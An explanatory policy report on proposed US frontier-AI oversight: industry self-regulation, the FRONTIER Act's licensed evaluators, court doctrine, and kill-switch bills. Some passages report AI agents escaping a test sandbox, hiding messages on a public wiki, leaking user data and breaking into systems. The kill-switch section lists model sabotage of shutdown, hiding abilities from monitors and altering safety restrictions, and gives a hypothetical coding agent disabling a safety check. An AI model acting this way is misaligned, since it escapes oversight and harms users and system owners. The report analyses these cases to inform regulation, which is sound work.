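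INPO's secrecy makes plant staff more likely to admit mistakes to colleagues from another utility, because the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people who live near a plant can't find out its rating, and outsiders can't judge whether INPO is too lenient.

Even the government has incomplete access to INPO's records. When someone requested INPO records under the Freedom of Information Act in 2019, NRC (2019) replied that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to certain reports in which plants share their operating experience. The agency had refused a similar request in 2008. In 1990, two members of Congress who were worried about the NRC's relationship with INPO asked for a review of how the agency used INPO's evaluations. They thought the evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work if it used them properly, according to GAO (1991).

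An AI body could keep the frank reports confidential but publish its decisions. For example, if a tester finds a new way to get a model to design a pathogen, the method should stay secret. The public could still learn that the model had failed a biological test and what the developer had to do before releasing it.

### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

FINRA and INPO are each backed by a government agency. The SEC can itself act against a broker, and the NRC can close a plant. CAISI tests AI models but can't order a developer to do anything, and when the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, it had to use export law. A private AI body would therefore need a new law or a more powerful partner than CAISI. Otherwise a developer could ignore it, as Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO.

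AI developers share losses to some extent. Two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A catastrophe involving any frontier model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. In an ordinary incident, however, a developer may gain from a competitor's trouble, because customers who lost access to Fable could switch to GPT. In 1979 most utilities had little to gain from a neighbor's failure because they sold power in separate regions. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. Congress could create one, which would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' security.

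FINRA's members compete fiercely, so rival companies can share a regulator, but only if none of them can leave. Thomas points out that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead," and that OpenAI cut its testing time. If every developer had to run the same tests, developers would lose less business by being careful.

Compliance would be harder to measure in AI than in finance or nuclear power. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's trades with the customer's instructions, and a nuclear inspector can count unplanned shutdowns or measure workers' radiation doses. AI testers have no agreed measure of how much a model would help an attacker, so an industry body would often have to rely on judgment, and its members would have a stake in the result.

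### From the Frontier Model Forum to a regulator

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023, is the closest thing the AI industry has to INPO. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. The Forum funds safety research and helps its members develop common approaches to managing risk. Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* credits it with concrete progress on safety frameworks and tests but questions whether companies that profit from AI can regulate themselves. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal power to punish anyone.

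In his April essay, Thomas proposed turning the Forum into a regulator. Congress would require large developers to join and would create an agency to supervise it. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to run more tests and fix any problems before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could sue to suspend the model if the Forum did nothing.

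Google adopted part of this idea in June. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new "frontier AI regulatory organization" that could draw on the Forum's guidelines. At first, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Compliance is easier to measure than danger, but a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Companies could also fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the organization confidentially. Tests of the models themselves against common standards would come later. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to decide what counts as an AI problem.

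On July 14, Hassabis went further, proposing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers voluntarily submit models to a body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, with a mostly independent board.

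Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that several competitors welcomed the plan, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. However, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei prefers a federal agency that can block a release, while Altman wants an international forum led by the United States.

The administration's version would put the new body under the SEC, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop that version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the tests and funding were still unclear. In early September, the administration was reportedly still considering the idea. The voluntary accord that Trump and AI leaders signed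 later that month relies on outside auditors instead.

### Handing government power to a private body

American courts let a private organization use government power only if a government agency supervises and controls it. This rule is called the private nondelegation doctrine, and a long legal dispute over how it applies to horse racing could decide what an industry body for AI may do.

In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down the rulemaking part in 2022 because the FTC couldn't reject a rule it considered bad policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the Authority's rules, copying the law that governs FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking part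 have upheld it.

They disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (June 2026), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority can't investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's involvement. The court gave the example of a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the court thought this came too late because the penalty normally takes effect while the person appeals.

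The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can control enforcement by changing the rules. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority kept operating in most of the country. As of July, three states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority planned to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision.

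FINRA has a stronger legal position because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors or cancel its registration. But Alpine Securities, a brokerage FINRA tried to expel, argued that a private body shouldn't have such power. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). One judge would have gone further because the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations or initial decisions, as Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains.

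The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact, though Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) warns that other challenges could follow. In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), the judge said Alpine would have to take its argument that it has a right to a jury trial directly to an appeals court.

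These cases suggest that a private AI body could write rules and run tests if a federal agency could overrule it. Letting the private body withdraw a model on its own would be much riskier. If the model were a startup's only product, the company might go bankrupt before any official had looked at the evidence. Alpine won its injunction over a similar danger. It would be safer for the private body to recommend a withdrawal and a government official to decide, within hours if necessary, which would also answer the Fifth Circuit's main objection.

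### When rivals agree to hold back

Antitrust law is a separate obstacle because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If the three leading developers agreed not to release any model above a certain level of ability, none would risk losing customers to a better product from the others. A court could see this as an illegal agreement to limit supply, even if their fears about such models were sincere.

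Saying that the agreement is for safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy buildings. An industry body can also break the law by cutting off one company. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to disconnect a Texas dealer's private telephone lines without telling him why or letting him respond.

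Developers have more freedom to share testing methods or warn one another about jailbreaks, because neither involves withholding a product. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions would almost certainly need legal protection. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust liability. But this would give more influence to the president, who could decide which agreements to sponsor.

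### Should developers judge one another?

The best practical argument for an industry body is expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than the government normally pays. A body funded by industry could hire such people and change its tests quickly. Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom, but Thomas points out that it never has.

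He also makes a political argument. The Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a new AI agency would probably follow the president's wishes. The president couldn't fire a private board. This is a serious advantage after the events of June, although the supervising agency would still answer to the president and could pressure the board.

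The strongest objection is that the leading developers would judge their competitors. FINRA's disciplinary panels usually include people from the industry, and with more than 3,000 firms it can find some who have little to gain from the outcome. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, nearly all of them competing for the same customers. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to separate sincere concern from commercial interest, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

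Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands, and that the cost of complying won't keep anyone out of a business that already requires billions of dollars. He is probably right about the cost, but delay is a bigger concern, because a month's wait could let a competitor release first. Members might instead go easy on one another because each expects to need approval soon.

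A board with mostly independent members would help only if those members were really independent. Under Thomas's plan, an independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the independent ones. He thinks this would produce members the industry respects, but it would also let developers block a tough critic.

In the horse-racing case, the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that the Authority unfairly lets people regulate their competitors, and the trial court had found no proof that its directors had a competing financial interest. Board members elected by AI developers would be much easier to challenge on that ground. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry, partly because their interests might conflict with those of the companies they were regulating.

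Congress could reduce these problems by letting developers help write general rules but keeping them out of decisions about particular models. Full-time staff with no financial ties to any developer would run the tests, and the independent board members would hear disputes. Engineers on loan from a developer could help design a hacking test, for example, but would not see a competitor's unreleased model or vote on whether it passed.

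## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private evaluators

Private evaluators can be independent of the industry they evaluate. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess the safety practices of the largest AI developers. The models themselves would not need licenses, so a developer could release a new one without anyone's permission.

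Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer draft that the two had released in June, and Trahan announced a substantial revision in November.

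### Three tiers of developer

The July bill applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Duties increase with the developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
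| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO |

A developer has to pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A lab that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or IVO, even if its models were the most capable in the world.

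A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### What an evaluator would do

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

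To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. An IVO loses its license if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous. It can keep the license in the second case if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

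Each very large developer chooses and hires an IVO. The IVO can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report must describe any important limits on its access. Its work also covers models the developer uses only internally.

At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the department sees them. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers that response adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier finding, it has seven days to file a new report.

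Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would have an expected cost of $10 billion. It would seem to pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion, although many people would find that risk intolerable. Two honest IVOs could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because nobody knows how to estimate its expected benefits or its catastrophic risk well.

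The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year after the first available IVO received its license. The first reports might not arrive until two years or more after the bill became law.

### Incidents and fines

A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

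The post also points out that developers would have to report three kinds of incident even if they caused no harm: stolen or altered model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The bill's fourth kind does require harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under these rules. In August, after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, asked for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

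The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The US attorney general could sue to collect it, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. A developer could face this fine for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or filing a misleading response.

But the July bill has no clear penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice. A developer must explain its response and follow its own published framework. If it honestly reported that it planned to change very little, and the IVO called this inadequate, it could still release the model. The Commerce Department could stop the release only if the danger was imminent.

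### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its training and internal use. An order can apply to particular users or uses, so the Secretary could block a model's hacking tools and leave the rest running.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if there is no time. This order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show the evidence and justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Every order must state what would end it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

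Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June order cut off customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for less than three weeks, so a provisional order of similar length could end before a judge considered it.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This improves considerably on the improvised use of export law against Anthropic. However, the rule applies only when the government cites that kind of risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited foreign military-intelligence users in his June letter, and a future secretary could argue that they pose a different kind.

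### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private evaluators comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In a 2019 paper and its 2023 successor, *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*, they proposed "regulatory markets," in which governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. For example, a government might set an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars. Each car company would then have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would work out how to keep accidents below that rate.

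Hadfield and Clark thought that governments lacked the skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI. They thought private regulators could pay higher salaries, and that competition would push them to find cheaper and better methods. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work."

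Several evaluators with different tests could also keep one bad method from letting every developer's model through, although each developer would normally have only one IVO.

An IVO would have less power than the regulators Hadfield and Clark imagined, because it could only recommend changes. But it would have the same commercial problem, since an evaluator known for leniency may win more business if developers can choose their evaluator. Hadfield and Clark recognized this danger and relied on the government to revoke the licenses of regulators that were too lenient with their clients.

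That threat works best when bad results appear quickly. A government could compare the crash rates of two self-driving fleets within months, but AI catastrophes should be rare. If a strict evaluator's clients had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lax evaluator's had a 2% chance, the strict evaluator would have about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one about 90%. The Under Secretary could learn almost nothing from their records and would have to judge their methods directly.

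Licensing and supervising IVOs takes the same expertise that the government hoped to get from the private sector. The Under Secretary would need staff who could tell a good plan for testing biological risks from a bad one and read the reports carefully. The bill lets the department charge developers fees to cover the cost of registration, but it doesn't provide similar fees for licensing and supervising IVOs.

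The market would also be very small, since probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large developers. An IVO with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. The government might hesitate to punish a weak IVO if there were only one or two others to take over its work. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the market was competitive and independent.

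### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on private auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to hire a licensed auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on 473 factories over two years and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

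The researchers randomly selected 233 of the factories for the new system, and the others kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The technicians also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the technicians found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

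Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The factories' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. Someone else could also repeat the auditors' measurements, but an IVO's opinion about whether a developer has taken enough care is much harder to check. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a license alone doesn't keep a checker honest when the company it checks is also its customer.

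### The PIP breast implants

Europe relies on private certifiers for many products. National governments approve certifiers called "notified bodies." The maker of a high-risk medical device chooses and pays one of them, and it decides whether the maker can sell the device across the EU. The EU AI Act uses similar bodies for some high-risk AI systems.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved implants containing medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants.

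TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave employees time to hide the evidence. The inspectors assessed the company's quality system but didn't test the implants or examine the purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying the wrong silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

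PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, though the firm maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud. One scandal can't show how often certifiers fail, but TÜV Rheinland did roughly what the rules required and still missed the fraud for a decade. EU rules now require surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

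### How the July bill compares

The July bill resembles Gujarat's old system in the most important respect, because developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. It forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's results, but it leaves conflicts of interest among IVOs to the Commerce Department's rules. The bill itself would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

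The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. But officials would have to decide to order one, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that technicians might check any factory. Random checks would probably deter careless work better, and they would be harder to use against a company the administration disliked.

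The bill gives IVOs much better access than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. An IVO could ask to see a developer's records and systems throughout the year, not only during a scheduled visit. But its main task is to judge the developer's framework, policies and precautions, and the bill doesn't explicitly require it to test each model itself. The Commerce Department should add that requirement. Otherwise an IVO could approve sensible procedures and overlook a dangerous model, much as TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and overlooked the silicone.

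The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious injury. Without some protection, an evaluator might be unable to get insurance, since one disaster could bankrupt it. But the women who sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence would have had no case under this rule. Capping evaluators' liability would give them more reason to be careful than removing nearly all of their liability.

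Whistleblowers could also expose a weak evaluator. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the bill for giving them no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report critical safety incidents. But an engineer who saw a developer mislead its IVO might not have an incident to report.

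The White House's voluntary accord has the same weakness as the July bill, and its auditors don't need a license. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The November revision

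On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, the government would assign evaluators to developers. Officials could issue corrective orders, and a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

Having the government assign evaluators addresses the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but an official who could pick any evaluator could send a harsh one to a company that had criticized the president and a lenient one to a friend's company. A random draw among qualified IVOs would prevent this. Evaluators should also receive their fees from a common fund, because a developer that pays its evaluator directly could influence it by delaying payment or offering other work.

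Assignment also removes some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, since an IVO would no longer need to attract customers. The government could replace that incentive by giving more work to evaluators whose findings others can reproduce. It could also give evaluators a model in which researchers have hidden a dangerous ability and see who finds it.

Corrective orders would close the other large gap. Under the July bill, officials who learned of a serious but not imminent danger could mostly only ask for more reports. A corrective order would let them require a better filter or tighter security. PIP shows why evaluators' findings need this kind of follow-up, since an evaluator with no power to compel changes may have little reason to look for problems.

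The revision still leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgment. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as the least prescriptive of three major bills and note that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Assigning an honest evaluator helps less if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

### From preemption to a federal minimum

The three versions treat state laws very differently. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI model development. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups criticized this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers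 of advanced AI.

The July bill narrowed the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. But it dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed the law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

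Developers have a reasonable case for a single set of rules, because if three states each required a different safety report on the same model, engineers would spend time on paperwork that made nobody safer. The July bill would give states a role in enforcing the federal rules, but it would override state laws long before any IVO had filed a report. Its ban on state incident-reporting rules covers AI models in general, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. A state apparently couldn't require a smaller developer to report a dangerous incident, even though no federal rule would require it.

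The November version would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. This protects against a weak or badly run federal system. If the Commerce Department licensed lenient evaluators, California could still demand more. But the strictest large state could in practice set the rule for everyone, much as California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways affected passengers in other states.

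This change may also make the bill harder to pass. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan is still talking to him. A single national standard was a large part of what he had offered his party. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Government testers

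The main alternative to licensed private evaluators is for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to examine the models itself. The SAFE AI Act, a draft released in early December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would write a Center for AI Security and Innovation into law, which could make the government's testing role more secure.

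CAISI doesn't need to please developers to stay in business, and it can use classified information about how foreign governments might misuse a model. The PIP case also provides some support for government inspection. In 2000, an FDA inspector visited the factory to check saline implants made for the American market and found serious manufacturing violations. TÜV Rheinland, meanwhile, continued to certify the company.

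But CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary. After officials told it to pause its public reports in 2026, outsiders had no other government tester in the United States to turn to. A private evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding more freely, though an administration that licensed and assigned evaluators could pressure them too.

More government testing doesn't guarantee safer behavior, either. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and the same colleagues had the regulator inspect randomly chosen factories much more often. This barely reduced pollution, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme violators, whom the extra visits seldom found. AI developers will need to expect consequences for ordinary failures as well as imminent catastrophes, no matter who tests their models.

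The two approaches can also work together, with IVOs doing most of the testing and CAISI repeating a random sample of it on the same models. This would take far fewer government experts than having CAISI test everything, and an IVO would not know in advance which of its results CAISI would check.

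## Bills that would let the government stop a model

Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model, including the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown on its own authority, but only after an incident. A bill that Anthropic drafted would require the government to persuade a judge first. A 2024 Senate bill would have let officials block a model before its release. The proposals also differ in how much danger officials must show and how long an order can last.

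### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other computers, but they escaped. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the attackers as a swarm of 700 agents.

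The incident shows that OpenAI could not keep powerful hacking agents inside a test. It doesn't show that the models had developed goals of their own, because OpenAI had prompted them to look for complicated ways into computer systems. According to LawAI, OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broken into a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government.

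### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law." Lieu and Moran also point out that developers have no legal duty to keep a working off switch.

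The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The bill imposes duties on companies that run such a system, offer it to others as an online or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

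If the revenue test refers to one particular system, every new model would escape the law until at least the following January. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would carry out the law for the department, could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which it must do every year.

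Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users or uses, and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could issue an emergency order if it found, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these had occurred:

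- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or could shut it down.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

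Only one of these four triggers requires any harm. If a coding agent turned off a safety check to finish a customer's task faster, that could count as a loss of control, and the company might have to report it within 15 days. A developer with millions of users could have thousands of such cases. The department's response must be proportionate, so a court would probably overturn a full shutdown over a trivial incident. But officials would have grounds for some kind of order against almost any large developer.

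The bill is too narrow in another respect. The incident must already have occurred, so officials who discovered that a model could help terrorists make a pathogen might have to wait until the pathogen had killed 10 people.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test. The department could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would have more trouble with the model that OpenAI was not yet offering to anyone. The bill's text is dated July 13, around the time the break-in became public, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they knew what had happened.

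A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The bill doesn't limit how long an order can last.

The bill went to committee and does not appear to have had a vote. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

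### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by petitioning a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

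Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the private evaluators who had examined the model. Courts often defer somewhat to agencies on technical facts, so the department would have a harder case to make than usual.

The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not issuing an order. The objection is only partly fair, because the department would first have to show a risk of many casualties or enormous damage. But telling a judge to weigh only the harm from an order could change the decision when a disaster is possible but unlikely.

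Anthropic had asked for more in June, when Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block or reverse unsafe releases. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Unlike the October draft, it did not limit the government to imminent dangers. Hashim attributes the change to Anthropic's focus on protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. That seems plausible, since the draft would have been a good defense against what happened to the company in June.

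Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent chemical or workplace dangers, but also wanted to guard against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed." The company plans to rewrite the clauses that override state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to revisit the casualty and damage thresholds, which came from California law. Nobody appears to have introduced the draft in Congress.

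### Blocking a model before release

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would have designed a test of how much a model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. Developers would have run the test and submitted the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the model's release if the developer had not reduced these risks enough.

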